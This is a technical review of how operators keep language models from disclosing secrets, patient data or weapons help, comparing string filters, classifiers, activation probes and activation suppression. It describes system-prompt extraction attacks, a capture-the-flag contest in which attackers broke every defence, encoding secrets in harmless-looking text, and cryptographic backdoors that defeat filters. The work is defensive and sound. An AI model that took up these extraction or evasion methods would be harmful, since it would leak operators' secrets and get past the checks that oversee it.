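# Representation-level vetoes versus token filters for preventing specific disclosures by deployed language models

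## What has to be kept from coming out, and where a system can stop it

A language model is a program that replies to a prompt by continuing the text one small piece at a time. Companies use these models in customer-service chats, search pages and coding tools. The company that runs a model, its operator, usually needs to keep certain information out of every reply, such as a password in the model's instructions, a patient's address or a working method for making a nerve agent.

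Operators have four ways to prevent a disclosure of this kind. A string filter, also called a blocklist or token filter, is ordinary code that blocks or redacts text containing a listed string or pattern. A text classifier is a separate trained model that reads the prompt, the reply or both, and scores how likely they are to break a policy. The other two methods use the model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes while producing each word. An activation probe is a small classifier that reads the activations without changing them. Activation suppression changes them during generation so that the model does not produce the content. Any block that depends on activations is a representation-level veto.

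The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, ranks sensitive information disclosure second in the third version of its top ten risks for language-model applications. OWASP published the list on 4 August 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. SC Media reports that the list also includes "hidden context exposure". The ranking reflects practitioners' judgement rather than a count of incidents.

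### How far the content can be listed in advance

Some secrets are exact strings that the operator already knows. An operator who puts an access token (a password for software) into a chatbot's instructions can also give it to a filter, which can then search every reply for that string.

Nobody can list every phone number, card number or patient record, but each kind forms a recognisable class. A pattern for phone numbers will find most of them and will also match some order numbers with the same number of digits. Patient records are harder to detect because a sentence linking a name to an illness has no fixed form, and whether it is an improper disclosure depends on who is asking.

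Hazardous instructions differ from harmless text only in meaning. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained text classifiers to block chemical-weapons help, using rules written in plain language. The rules allowed explanations of high-school chemistry and the properties of household chemicals, but not help with acquiring, purifying or scaling up the production of restricted chemicals. Much of the vocabulary is the same in both categories. In biology the line is so hard to draw that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked and sent to a less capable model, an arrangement known as a fallback. Anthropic accepted that many legitimate users would be worse off.

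These classes also differ in where the content is stored, which determines whether an operator needs a block at all. SC Media's *OWASP's playbook for preventing AI data leaks* reports that OWASP's first advice is to keep personal data and keys away from the model, and to give the model access only to what its task requires. This is nearly always possible for a password, because ordinary software can hold it and use it on the model's behalf. It is partly possible for patient records, since a clinic's assistant needs some records but rarely all of them. This advice does little about hazardous knowledge that the model absorbed in training, because that knowledge is spread through the model's weights, the fixed numbers that training produced.

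### The path of one reply

Suppose a shop runs a support bot and, against that advice, puts the access token "AX-7741" in the bot's system prompt, the standing instructions that customers do not see. A customer then sends a message, and the model would reply with the access token if no safeguard stopped it.

The software first joins the system prompt and the customer's message into one text. A string filter is of little use at this point, because the operator has deliberately put the code in the system prompt and the customer's message does not contain it. A text classifier can score the message and reject it if the score exceeds a threshold chosen by the operator.

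A system that judges only the request can block prompts that would have drawn a harmless reply. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) gave about 6,000 prompts to seven open-weight models and had another model judge the nearly 42,000 replies. Although 53% of the prompts were labeled "malicious", only 8.5% drew a harmful reply from any of the seven models, and just 18 prompts drew one from all seven. Part of this gap comes from the labels, since some source datasets used "malicious" for attempts to override a model's instructions and others used it for requests for harm. A "safe" reply may also be a refusal, in which case the user would have lost nothing by being turned away earlier. Still, the result shows that whether a reply is harmful depends on the model as well as the request.

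If the message passes, the software cuts the whole text into tokens, which in this sense are fragments of text and have nothing to do with access tokens. "AX-7741" might become "AX", "-", "77" and "41". Each fragment turns into a list of numbers, and the list passes through a stack of layers. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe what a layer does to it. An attention block brings in information from earlier positions in the text, a feed-forward block processes the result, and each block adds its output to the running list. In the notation of *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026), the state after layer ℓ is

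h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention(ℓ) + feed-forward(ℓ).

These states are among the model's activations, which researchers also call "representations". A model with 28 layers and 3,584 numbers per state produces about 100,000 such numbers for every token of the conversation. For the bot to write the code, attention has to carry information about "AX-7741" from the system prompt to the place where the reply is being written. A probe can check the activations at a chosen layer for signs of that information. Activation suppression acts during the same part of the computation by altering the state at one or more layers, so that later layers work with the altered numbers.

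After the last layer, the model multiplies the final state by a matrix with one column for each token in its vocabulary, which gives every token a score. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. The software draws the next token from that distribution, appends it to the text and repeats the process. Ordinary code could set the probability of a listed token to zero before each draw, but harmless text often needs the same tokens. For example, a bot that can never write "77" cannot quote an order number with 77 in it.

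So string filters normally work one stage later, on assembled text, where "AX", "-", "77" and "41" have been joined into a string that the filter can compare with its list. An output text classifier works on the same text. If the reply conveys the code in some other form, the string filter finds no match, and the classifier has to recognise the disclosure from its meaning.

### Reading activations and changing them

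The two representation-level methods are easily confused because both use the model's internal representations. The literature has distinguished them since at least 2023, when, according to *REVEAL* (2026), Zou and colleagues set out "representation engineering" and paired "representation reading" with "representation control". A survey, *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025), describes them as successive steps, in which one first finds how the model represents a concept and then uses that finding to steer its behaviour. It also notes that an edit to the weights is made once, whereas a change to activations has to be repeated on every new input.

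A probe only produces a score, typically from a weighted sum of the model's activations. Ordinary code then uses the score to refuse the request, halt the reply or hand the request to a fallback. Until that code acts, the probe has no effect on the model's text. If the probe wrongly flags a request, the user can see the refusal and complain. Activation suppression changes the reply itself, for example by subtracting a steering vector (a direction in activation space linked to some behaviour), and need not trigger an alarm. When it goes wrong, the user may get a worse answer with no record of the error in the log.

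Being able to read a property from a model's activations is also weak evidence that changing them there will change the model's output. Wang, Dang and colleagues tested this in *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026), using emotions in three models that handle text, sound and images. In the main model, a probe read emotion best at the last of 28 layers. Adding a "joy" direction at that layer raised an outside classifier's joy score for the model's text by 0.02, no more than a random direction did. Adding it at four earlier layers together raised the score by 0.55.

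Wang and colleagues put the gap at about 26-fold, but this overstates the effect of position because it compares injection at one layer with injection at four. A single injection at layer 18 gave 0.15, with a margin of error that just reached zero. All of these figures come from 30 prompts and concern emotion rather than secrets. Still, an operator whose probe reliably detects "AX-7741" at some layer has no reason yet to think that an edit at that layer would keep the code out of the reply.

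### Replies that appear word by word

Most chat products stream replies, showing the text as the model produces it. *From Judgment to Interference* (Li, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) describes the problem this creates for any check that runs on finished text. Showing the text immediately lets the user read the harmful part before the check can withdraw it, while holding the text until the check finishes delays the reply.

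Amazon's cloud service offers customers both options, and AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes the drawbacks of each. In the default, synchronous mode, the service holds chunks of the reply until it has scanned them, which adds some delay. In asynchronous mode, it sends chunks immediately while scanning them in the background, and blocks only those that come after a detection. Asynchronous mode doesn't support masking sensitive information, which makes sense because a phone number can't be masked before the user sees it if it is already on the screen.

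How much text has to wait depends on what the filter is looking for. A string filter that looks for exactly "AX-7741" needs to hold back at most six characters, and only when they could be the start of the code, so no customer would notice the delay. Drupal's open-source *Sensitive Content Stream Filter* suppresses everything between a start marker and a stop marker, so it holds text until the stop marker arrives or the buffer passes a limit, by default 8,192 bytes, which is several pages. A classifier that must understand a whole answer before judging it would have to hold the whole answer, which, as *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) notes, removes the speed advantage of streaming.

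The alternative is a detector that runs during generation and stops the reply partway. Sharma and colleagues trained their output classifier to predict, at every token, whether the complete reply would be harmful, and the stream ends once the score passes a threshold. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that checks tokens in batches and scores them together with the preceding conversation.

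Li and colleagues built a monitor that raises an alarm once k tokens have scored as harmful. Raising k increased precision, the share of alarms that were correct, from about 0.84 to 0.98, but lowered recall, the share of harmful replies caught, from about 0.99 to 0.91. On average, the monitor needed only the first 18% of a reply.

That average may be misleading. *HaloGuard 2.0* points out that in typical collections nearly every harmful reply is harmful from its first token, so a detector can do well by judging the prompt and ignoring the answer. Replies that turn harmful late are a harder test. A detector working mid-reply also can't see the rest of the reply. *FreoStream* (2026) attributes two kinds of error to this limitation, blocking sensitive but harmless replies and missing harmful ones when someone is deliberately working around the safeguard.

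Stopping a reply partway works much better for some content than for other content. A synthesis route that breaks off after a fifth of its steps is of limited use, but a detector that fires just after the last character of a seven-character string like "AX-7741" has failed completely. Mishra and colleagues suggest holding back the first tokens until the first check, which adds a short delay and protects only the opening of the reply.

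Detectors that read activations may have an advantage here, because the state that produces "AX" exists before "AX" reaches the screen. *AERIC* (2026) presents a monitor meant to act in that interval. It added 2.34% to average response time on 63 harmful prompts given to one 8-billion-parameter model.

A system can also fail to stop a disclosure it has detected. During red-teaming of Sharma and colleagues' system, in which people were paid to try to defeat the safeguard, one report appeared to show a complete success. The classifier had flagged the content, but a deployment error let through up to 128 more tokens after the flag.

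### Four measures

The first measure is the bypass rate, the share of attempts that obtain the protected content despite the safeguard. It means little unless we also know how many attempts an attacker gets. If each attempt independently has a 5% chance of success, someone who tries 14 times has a better than even chance of succeeding at least once. Testers therefore also report hours of effort.

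What counts as a successful attack also depends on the content. Sharma and colleagues worry most about a universal jailbreak, one strategy that defeats a safeguard on most or all questions in a domain, because a non-expert trying to make a weapon needs many reliable answers. A single leak of "AX-7741", by contrast, discloses everything the safeguard was meant to protect.

Collateral damage is the harm done to legitimate use. It is usually measured by the false-positive rate, the share of harmless exchanges that the safeguard flags. Operators can move the threshold to get fewer false positives but more bypass, or the reverse. Anthropic describes this choice as the size of a "safety margin". A wider margin blocks more harmless requests but gives more assurance that harmful ones will not get through. The company set a wider margin for Fable 5 than for earlier models. For activation suppression,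 the false-positive rate misses part of the damage, because replies can get worse even when nothing is flagged.

Delay includes the wait before the first word and any interruptions after it, and compute is the extra processing the operator pays for. A string comparison adds almost no delay or compute, while a text classifier requires running another model. A probe reuses activations the protected model computes anyway.

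Auditability is how well someone can establish afterwards what was blocked, which rule blocked it, and whether the block was correct. A string filter does best, since the log can show the list entry that matched. A text classifier leaves a score, and Sharma and colleagues' approach also provides written categories to check the score against. A probe leaves a score too, but it is derived from numbers that nobody can read directly. Activation suppression may leave no record of a particular decision unless the operator builds one.

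### When harmful exchanges are rare

When harmful exchanges are rare, even an accurate detector can be wrong most of the time it fires. If 100 of 1 million exchanges are harmful, a detector that catches 95% of them with a false-positive rate of 0.1% will catch 95 and miss 5. It will also flag about 1,000 of the 999,900 harmless exchanges, so only about 9% of its roughly 1,095 alarms will be right. For half the alarms to be right, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.01%.

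This is hard to see in test sets, because they contain far more harmful material than ordinary traffic does. In Mishra and colleagues' test set, 3.56% of the exchanges were harmful. Their best text classifier, a fine-tuned version of Llama Guard, caught 87.6% of them, and 74.9% of its alarms were correct. Those figures imply a false-positive rate of about 1.1%. The table shows results for both detectors at both levels of harm, per million exchanges.

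| Detector | Harmful exchanges | Caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% caught, 0.1% false positives | 35,600 | 33,820 | 964 | 97% |
| 95% caught, 0.1% false positives | 100 | 95 | 1,000 | 9% |
| Mishra and colleagues' best classifier | 35,600 | 31,186 | 10,450 | 75% |
| Mishra and colleagues' best classifier | 100 | 88 | 10,800 | 0.8% |

Each detector is the same in both of its rows. Researchers therefore often report the catch rate at a fixed false-positive rate, which does not depend on how common harm is. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) had Claude Fable 5 rate each conversation after responding. At a 1% false-positive rate, these ratings flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged, so the figure measures agreement with another classifier.

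A 1% false-positive rate over a million harmless exchanges produces 10,000 false alarms. That many would be hard to defend if each led to a refusal, but may be acceptable if each only prompted a closer look. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) make the same distinction in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*. At a 1% false-positive rate, their best probe caught 43% of the exchanges it was meant to find, which they judged too weak for a monitor whose errors directly affect users. They proposed using it as the first stage of a cascade, in which a detector that needs little computing screens every exchange and passes only some to a detector that needs more. A false alarm at the first stage uses a little extra computing, and the customer never learns of it.

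## What mathematics says filters can and cannot do

All the detectors described so far miss some harmful exchanges and flag some harmless ones. Better engineering could eliminate both errors for some disclosures, where a perfect filter is easy to write, but for others no program can be perfect, or none can be with a realistic amount of computing.

### Rules a program can enforce exactly

*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) defines a policy as a set B of forbidden outputs. A guard is any program that takes a prompt and an output and either blocks or passes the output. An exact guard blocks everything in B and passes everything else. The paper's main theorem assumes that the model can produce every finite string, given the right prompt and random choices. Under that assumption, an exact guard exists if and only if B is decidable, meaning that some algorithm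 always stops with the correct answer about whether a string is in B.

If such an algorithm exists, the guard can run it. Conversely, anyone with an exact guard can decide whether a string w is forbidden. They try prompts and random choices one after another until the model produces w, which must happen eventually, and then give that prompt and w to the guard. This procedure is a decision algorithm for B. Therefore, if B is undecidable, every guard errs on infinitely many strings, because a list of exceptions could correct any finite number of errors.

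The rule "Block any reply that contains 'AX-7741'" is decidable. The same is true of rules that block any phrase on a finite list, or any text that matches a pattern describing a regular language, which a simple machine can check in one pass. A phone-number pattern is one example, but the guard enforces exactly that pattern, so it also blocks order numbers that happen to match.

Amer and colleagues' theorem does not apply to real models, because they stop at a maximum length and so have finitely many possible outputs. An exact guard therefore always exists in principle, as a table with a verdict for every output. For replies of up to 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, the table would need more than 10^5000 entries. There may be a much shorter way to compute the same verdicts, but the theorem doesn't settle whether there is one for any particular system.

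### Rules about what a text does or means

In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) had already applied computability theory to outputs that are programs. They rely on Rice's theorem (1953), which shows that no algorithm can decide a property of what a program does, as opposed to how its text looks, for all programs unless every program has that property or none does.

To sketch the proof, suppose a filter could always tell whether a program will ever delete the user's files. For any program X, we could write a new program that runs X in isolation, so that X can't touch the files, and then deletes them. The new program deletes the files exactly when X finishes, so we could use the filter to determine whether X finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that for every program.

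This covers requests for code, including malware, but does not directly cover passwords, patient records or synthesis routes. Amer and colleagues extend the argument to messages that lead a recipient to a harmful act, but only for an idealised recipient who carries out any encoded program exactly, with unlimited time and memory. They say that it "is not a theorem about persuasion". They also point out that a harmful program can still be stopped when it runs, because a monitor that observes every action and can halt each one can exactly enforce a ban on listed actions, even though no filter could do so from the program's text.

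Glukhov and colleagues' other theorem is broader, because it applies to passwords as well as programs and holds for outputs of limited length. It assumes that a reader who knows the reversible rule used to rewrite a text can recover its content, so if the original is forbidden, the rewritten version must be forbidden too. It also assumes that the model can apply any such rule to its own reply.

Now suppose that some outputs are permitted and others forbidden. A group of permitted outputs can be paired one-to-one with an equally large group of forbidden ones, and this pairing is itself a reversible rule for rewriting text. A filter cannot distinguish an ordinary permitted text from the rewritten form of its forbidden partner. By the starting principle, it would have to forbid the permitted text too, which contradicts the assumption that the text was permitted. The only consistent policies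 are to permit everything or to forbid everything.

In the shop's case, "We open at nine" could stand for "AX-7741" to a reader with the right key, and nothing in the sentence would reveal it. The text of a reply therefore does not determine what its reader learns. The all-or-nothing conclusion goes further, because the proof treats a text as forbidden whenever some reader might hold a key. In practice, the customer would need a rule that works even though they don't know the secret in advance, and the model would have to apply it without mistakes. Glukhov and colleagues conceded that models in 2023 often made such mistakes, but expected tools that run code to help. Many models now have those tools.

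They also concede that the proof fails against a filter that sees both the prompt and the reply, since the prompt may contain the rule. Such a filter still has to work out what the prompt's instructions would do, which is also undecidable in general.

### Filters with less computing power than the model

A rule can be decidable and still take too long to check. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025), revised in 2026 as *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues prove that for some models, no prompt filter that runs much faster than the model can tell certain harmful prompts from harmless ones.

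The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These are puzzles that one person can create quickly but that nobody else can solve without a set amount of computing. The standard example starts from a number r and squares it t times, keeping only the remainder after division by n, where n is the product of two secret primes. The result is

r^(2^t) mod n.

Anyone who knows the primes p and q can reduce the exponent 2^t modulo (p − 1)(q − 1). With p = 7, q = 11, r = 2 and t = 10, the exponent 1,024 shrinks to 4, because 1,024 leaves remainder 4 when divided by 60. The answer is then 2^4 = 16. Without the primes, the solver has to do all ten squarings in order. With large primes and a large t, cryptographers believe that no shortcut exists and that extra processors don't help.

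Ball and colleagues combine this with a generator that turns random bits into harmless prompts from which the bits can later be recovered. The attacker replaces the random bits with a puzzle and a harmful instruction encrypted with the puzzle's solution. Both look random, so the prompt looks like any other harmless prompt. The model in the proof recovers the bits, solves the puzzle, decrypts the instruction and follows it. A faster filter that could recognise these prompts could also tell the puzzle from random bits in less than the required time, which contradicts the assumption.

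The theorem holds for any definition of harm, so it covers all the disclosures discussed here, but it is only about prompts. It also depends on the filter being weaker than the model. Ball and colleagues argue that this is realistic because the largest version of Llama Guard has around 12 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models it might protect. In the 2025 version they also prove results against any filter that runs in polynomial time (the usual formal meaning of "efficient"), but in those results the model cooperates with the attacker through a shared secret or a published key.

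Ball and colleagues admit that a model that searches its prompts for puzzles is contrived, and one could object that nobody would build it. They reply that weaknesses in cryptography have often looked artificial before someone exploited them, and they cite the 2016 theft of more than $60 million from Ethereum smart contracts. Their argument is a good reason to distrust a promise that a prompt filter will work for every model, though it isn't evidence that any deployed model behaves this way.

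Their theorem about outputs holds even for filters with more computing power than the model. The altered model hides a puzzle in its reply that is too hard for any efficient filter to solve, and the harm is whatever the outside world finds when it eventually solves it. The theorem therefore covers replies whose harm shows only later. Their example is a business plan that saves money by subtly recommending the exclusion of certain clients. They note that an output filter is trivial to build where harm is easy to recognise. A literal password is easy to recognise, and so are many weapons instructions, at least for an expert.

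### When a complete output filter works

Feng and Stiller (2026), in *Checking Leakage Witnesses Versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage*, turn that remark into a guarantee. Let M(p) be the model's reply to prompt p, and let J be a judge, a program that outputs 1 for a leak and 0 otherwise. Let s₀ be a known safe reply, so that J(s₀) = 0. The filtered system returns

- s₀ if J(M(p)) = 1
- M(p) if J(M(p)) = 0.

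The judge gives the final reply a 0 for every prompt. The filter leaves unchanged every reply the judge classifies as safe, so it harms legitimate use only when the judge makes an error.

The same guarantee is very hard to get for the unfiltered model. Feng and Stiller prove that certifying that a model never leaks the secret, over all prompts up to a given length, is co-NP-complete. They construct a model that treats the prompt as a list of true and false values for a logical formula, and prints the secret exactly when those values make the formula true. Certifying this model means proving that the formula has no solution, and nobody knows an efficient method that works for every formula. The filter avoids this problem because it has to check only the one reply it is given.

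If leakage means that the literal string "AX-7741" appears, the exact-match rule meets all the conditions. The judge searches the reply for those seven characters, and "I can't share that" is a safe replacement. The software must also check every reply before the customer sees it. The deployment error in Sharma and colleagues' red-teaming shows how this last condition can fail while the judge works correctly.

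The guarantee does not hold if leakage means that the customer learns the code, because a reply that spells out the digits in words conveys the code and passes the judge. Feng and Stiller allow the judge to include a decoder, which can cover spelled-out digits, translations and known encodings, but the guarantee then extends only to forms that the decoder recovers. Their model also treats each exchange separately, whereas Glukhov and colleagues show that several permitted replies can be combined into a forbidden one. Because the judge checks only the output, it also flags replies that reveal nothing new, such as one that quotes the code back to a customer who already had it and typed it into the chat.

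To block hazardous instructions, the operator would need a program that correctly recognises every dangerous answer. A trained text classifier can take the place of J. The filter is then guaranteed to block everything the classifier flags, but whether it blocks every dangerous answer depends on the classifier's accuracy.

### Whether access to activations removes the limits

Ball and colleagues conclude that "black-box access to the LLM will not suffice", and that a filter needs access to the model's internals and computing power comparable to the model's. Their theorems show at most that a guarantee covering every model requires access to the internals. They do not show that a probe, or any other particular use of that access, is enough, so they do not prove that representation-level vetoes work. Glukhov and colleagues left methods based on internal representations out of their analysis,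 and added that guarantees for those methods could be hard to establish.

Some of the proofs do not rule out a probe that succeeds where a prompt filter fails. In Ball and colleagues' construction, a fast prompt filter fails because it has too little compute to solve the puzzle. The model does solve it, so the decrypted instruction exists somewhere in its computation, and a probe in the right place could detect it without solving the puzzle itself. Similarly, a model that turns "AX-7741" into "We open at nine" has to process the code, so its activations will probably differ from those behind an innocent answer about opening hours. However, no theorem guarantees that a probe can recognise the decrypted instruction or the difference in activations. An output classifier may also catch the decrypted instruction once the model acts on it, so the result about prompts gives probes no clear advantage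 over output filters.

Undecidability limits probes too. With the weights fixed, the text so far determines a model's activations at each point, so a program with the weights can recompute them from the prompt and the reply. A probe is therefore a guard in Amer and colleagues' sense, and their theorem applies to it. If the policy is undecidable and the model can produce every string, the probe will err on infinitely many outputs.

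Activation suppression changes which outputs the model can produce, so that theorem doesn't cover it, but another theorem by Amer and colleagues does. If no program can list all the permitted outputs, any model that produces only permitted outputs will miss infinitely many of them. No program can list all harmless programs, so suppression that removed every harmful program from a model's possible outputs would also remove infinitely many harmless ones. Amer and colleagues don't draw these conclusions about activation-level methods. They say only that such methods can provide evidence about particular systems, and they warn against treating that evidence as a general guarantee.

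Haralambiev (2026), in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, makes the stronger claim that cryptography also defeats probes. The argument concerns a model that misbehaves on trigger inputs selected by a pseudorandom function. Without the function's secret key, nobody can efficiently predict the triggers better than by guessing. Haralambiev reasons that a probe cannot do better either, because activations can be computed efficiently from the input.

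This step seems to fail when the model itself detects the trigger. Such a model must have the key in its weights, so its activations depend on the key as well as the input. If one number inside the model is 1 when the trigger is present and 0 otherwise, a probe that reads this number will be right every time. The conclusion would also require assuming that someone could compute the activations without the key.

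The evidence is firmer that full access can be insufficient for a different task, inspecting a model before anyone uses it. As *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) recounts, Goldwasser and colleagues proved that for one simple class of models, an auditor with all the weights and training data cannot efficiently tell a model with a planted trigger from a clean one. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) argues that detection is not necessarily this hard when an attacker only corrupts the training data. It also notes that having the weights doesn't provide representative examples of the trigger. This matters for probes because they learn from examples of what they are supposed to catch.

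What remains is how accurate the probe is. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) expresses this as a single number,

γ = sensitivity + specificity − 1,

where sensitivity is another name for recall and specificity is 1 minus the false-positive rate. A perfect probe scores 1 and random guessing scores 0. McKenzie and colleagues' best probe scores 0.43 + 0.99 − 1 = 0.42 at a 1% false-positive rate. Only experiments can supply these figures, and they hold only for inputs like those in the experiment.

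### What the theorems leave open about ordinary traffic

A guard can err on infinitely many strings and still almost never err in use, because nearly all of those strings may never come up. Amer and colleagues prove that for any fixed distribution of outputs and any error rate above zero, there is a guard that blocks every forbidden output and wrongly blocks permitted ones less often than that rate. The guard passes the permitted outputs on a finite list that covers nearly all the traffic, and blocks everything else. To build it, somebody would still have to work out which outputs on the list are permitted.

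Attackers don't draw their outputs from that distribution. Amer and colleagues write the expected loss per use as at least ασλ, where α is attackers' share of uses, σ is the chance that an attacker gets a forbidden output past the guard, and λ is the minimum harm from such an output. If 1 use in 10,000 comes from an attacker and 5% of those succeed, there will be 5 successes per million uses. That would barely affect the guard's average error, but it may be far too many if the forbidden output is a weapon design. No theorem here gives the value of σ for a real system.

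Random testing has a similar limit. Feng and Stiller calculate that if 256 independent random prompts produce no leak, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the average leak rate is below about 1.16%. That bound still allows more than 11,000 leaks over a million prompts drawn the same way. Because it applies only to the average, a single rare prompt could still leak every time.

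## Tests of text filters on planted secrets and memorised text

To measure how often attackers get a secret past a filter, researchers plant secrets in a model's instructions and then try to extract them.

### An automated attacker against nine configurations

Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) report the result most favourable to string filters in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*. They gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro a system prompt with three secrets (an authentication token, a database ID and an escalation code), five routine instructions and a persona called SecureBot. They switched off Gemini's own safety filters so that the test would measure only the added defences. A second copy of Gemini, which had no access to the secrets, ran the attack.

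In each round, the attacking program sent ten prompts, and ordinary code scored the replies. The program then reworked the five best prompts for the next round and tried some new approaches.

A reply scored 0.30 for each secret it contained, 0.10 for the persona's name, and 0.05 for each run of seven or more consecutive words from the system prompt. Any score above zero counted as a leak. Most campaigns stopped at 0.90, the score for printing all three secrets, or after 500 rounds. With no defence, Gemini soon revealed its full system prompt. The table shows the results for the eight defended configurations.

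| Defence | Round in which the score reached 0.90 |
|---|---|
| Patterns and a text classifier that screen the user's prompt | 39 |
| Rules against disclosure in the system prompt | 49 |
| Markers that label the user's text as data | 84 |
| A statement that the system prompt outranks the user | 247 |
| Security rules at both ends of the prompt | 277 |
| String filter on the output | not reached in 500 |
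| All of these together | not reached in 500 |
| All of these except the output filter | not reached in 500 |

Four of the five defences that failed relied on the model under attack to enforce them. The fifth, prompt screening, ran outside that model but was the first to fail. Deep and colleagues explain that an operator can list three secrets but not every way of phrasing a request.

The failures usually came suddenly, after long stretches of scores near zero. In the first 25 rounds, the defence with security rules at both ends of the prompt leaked in 0.4% of attacks. Its worst score was 0.05, which means it revealed one phrase from the instructions. A test of a few hundred prompts would have made it look safe, but by round 277 its worst score was 0.95.

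Deep and colleagues also attacked three undefended models with their default safety settings on. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 revealed everything within 10 rounds, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 took 300 rounds to produce its highest-scoring reply, which contained all three secrets. Each model attacked itself, so part of this difference may come from how well each one attacks.

### Why the output filter scored zero

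Deep and colleagues tested the output filter alone and the full stack three times each, with 500 rounds per run, and recorded no leaks. They report 15,000 attacks in total, but six runs of 5,000 attacks make 30,000. Their figure matches the total for either configuration alone. The discrepancy matters little because, if the attacks were independent, no leaks in 15,000 would put the leak rate below 0.02% with 95% confidence, and 30,000 would halve that bound.

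The scoring is a bigger problem, because the filter and the scorer both checked replies for pieces of the system prompt. The filter had therefore already blocked nearly everything the scorer could have counted. A reply that conveyed the token in some other form would have passed the filter and scored zero.

In their discussion of future work, Deep and colleagues acknowledge that substring matching misses paraphrases and indirect disclosure, and that encoded output can evade it. They suggest adding an evaluator that judges meaning. They also report that some attacks obtained information without the model printing the secret. They tested only single messages, not conversations.

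The scoring probably weakened the attack as well. The program kept the highest-scoring prompts, but every prompt scored zero against the output filter, so it had no partial success to build on. It could still use the content of the replies, but 500 rounds tested the output filter less severely than defences that leaked occasional phrases.

So the zero is good evidence that the filter ran on every reply and kept the literal strings from reaching the user, but it is weak evidence that the attacker learned nothing.

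The paper gives too little attention to the full stack without its output filter, which leaked in 23 of 5,000 attacks, with a worst score of 0.10. Since one secret scores 0.30, none of those replies contained a secret, only the persona's name or a phrase or two of instructions. Defences that had each failed alone within 277 rounds together kept all three secret strings out of the replies for 500 rounds. This was a single run, and the scorer would have missed disguised secrets here too, but the result fits poorly with the paper's claim that every defence relying on the model eventually broke.

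Six of the seven authors work at Swept AI, which sells security testing for AI systems. The abstract advises operators to restrict sensitive systems to trusted staff until "tools like Swept AI" have verified their defences. This advice is in the company's commercial interest, but the main finding supports a defence that any operator could write in a few lines of code.

A test with a different scorer gave less reassuring results. In *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks*, Nayan, Ji and colleagues (2026) ran two adaptive attack programs against four open models and compared the prompts the attacker reconstructed with the real system prompts. Without a defence, the attacker recovered the exact prompt in 73–95% of cases. An output filter that removed prompt text cut this to 0–19%, but the similarity in meaning between the reconstructed and real prompts, where 1 is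 a perfect match, fell only from 0.81–0.99 to 0.33–0.63.

Nayan and colleagues did better with a system that reads the user's messages and looks for series of related requests. It held exact recovery to 1% and similarity to 0.25 or less, and added an average of 33 milliseconds per message. In tests on mixed traffic, it wrongly flagged up to 3.4% of harmless messages.

These figures concern whole system prompts, which can leak in paraphrase. A code like "AX-7741" has no paraphrase, so a disguised leak has to preserve every character in some recoverable form. That is harder for the model, but models had already done it in a 2024 contest.

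### A contest in which attackers had to name the secret

*Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (Debenedetti, Rando and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest held at a conference on machine-learning security. Each defending team protected a random six-character secret in the system prompt of GPT-3.5 or Llama-2 70B. Teams could add instructions, a string filter with access to the secret, and a second pass in which a language model edited the reply. Other teams then attacked, and succeeded if they submitted the correct secret, regardless of the form in which the bot had revealed it.

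The organisers accepted 44 of 72 submitted defences after checking that the bots remained useful. Attackers could keep trying, and they broke all 44 at least once, even though only 4% of attack chats (5,461 of 137,063) ended with the right secret.

All three winning defences put false secrets in the system prompt as decoys that the bot could reveal in place of the real one. They also used pattern matching to remove the real secret and some altered forms of it. Two of them also used ordinary code to change the capitalisation of every reply, then a language model to restore it.

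The secrets were case-sensitive, so changing the capitals destroyed part of the secret. Someone who learned six letters but not which were capitals would face 2^6 = 64 possibilities. The contest allowed ten guesses per defence, so guessing among these would succeed about 16% of the time.

The winning teams made little use of the editing model. Team Hestia used it only to restore capital letters, because it made unwanted changes when given more complicated instructions. Team RSLLM also used it to refuse suspicious replies, but relied little on this because adaptive attackers could get around it.

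These defences made the bots less useful. RSLLM found that the editing model could not reliably restore capitals for Llama-2, so that version of the bot wrote everything in lowercase, which would spoil names and much program code. When the third winner's filter found the secret or a decoy, it sent back the user's own message instead of the reply. The organisers' automatic check used questions from academic benchmarks with lenient thresholds, and would probably not have detected missing capitals.

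Six of the seven best defences protected Llama-2, although GPT-3.5 followed protective instructions better. Hestia's explanation was that Llama-2 usually altered the secret only slightly, which a filter could catch, whereas GPT-3.5 could disguise it in more complicated ways once it complied with an attacker. If this is right, string filters become less effective as models become more capable, and current models are far more capable than either of these.

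Attackers also succeeded more often when they sent more than one message. About 32% of successful chats contained multiple attacker messages, compared with 17.5% of unsuccessful ones. Debenedetti and colleagues note that filters could also help attackers confirm that they had the real secret, because some bots reacted differently when it appeared in a reply.

### Checking each token against memorised text

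A model can also reproduce passages it memorised in training. The operator then has billions of possible strings to block, and can't search all the training data for every word of every reply. Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) addressed this problem with MemFree decoding in *Preventing Generation of Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*.

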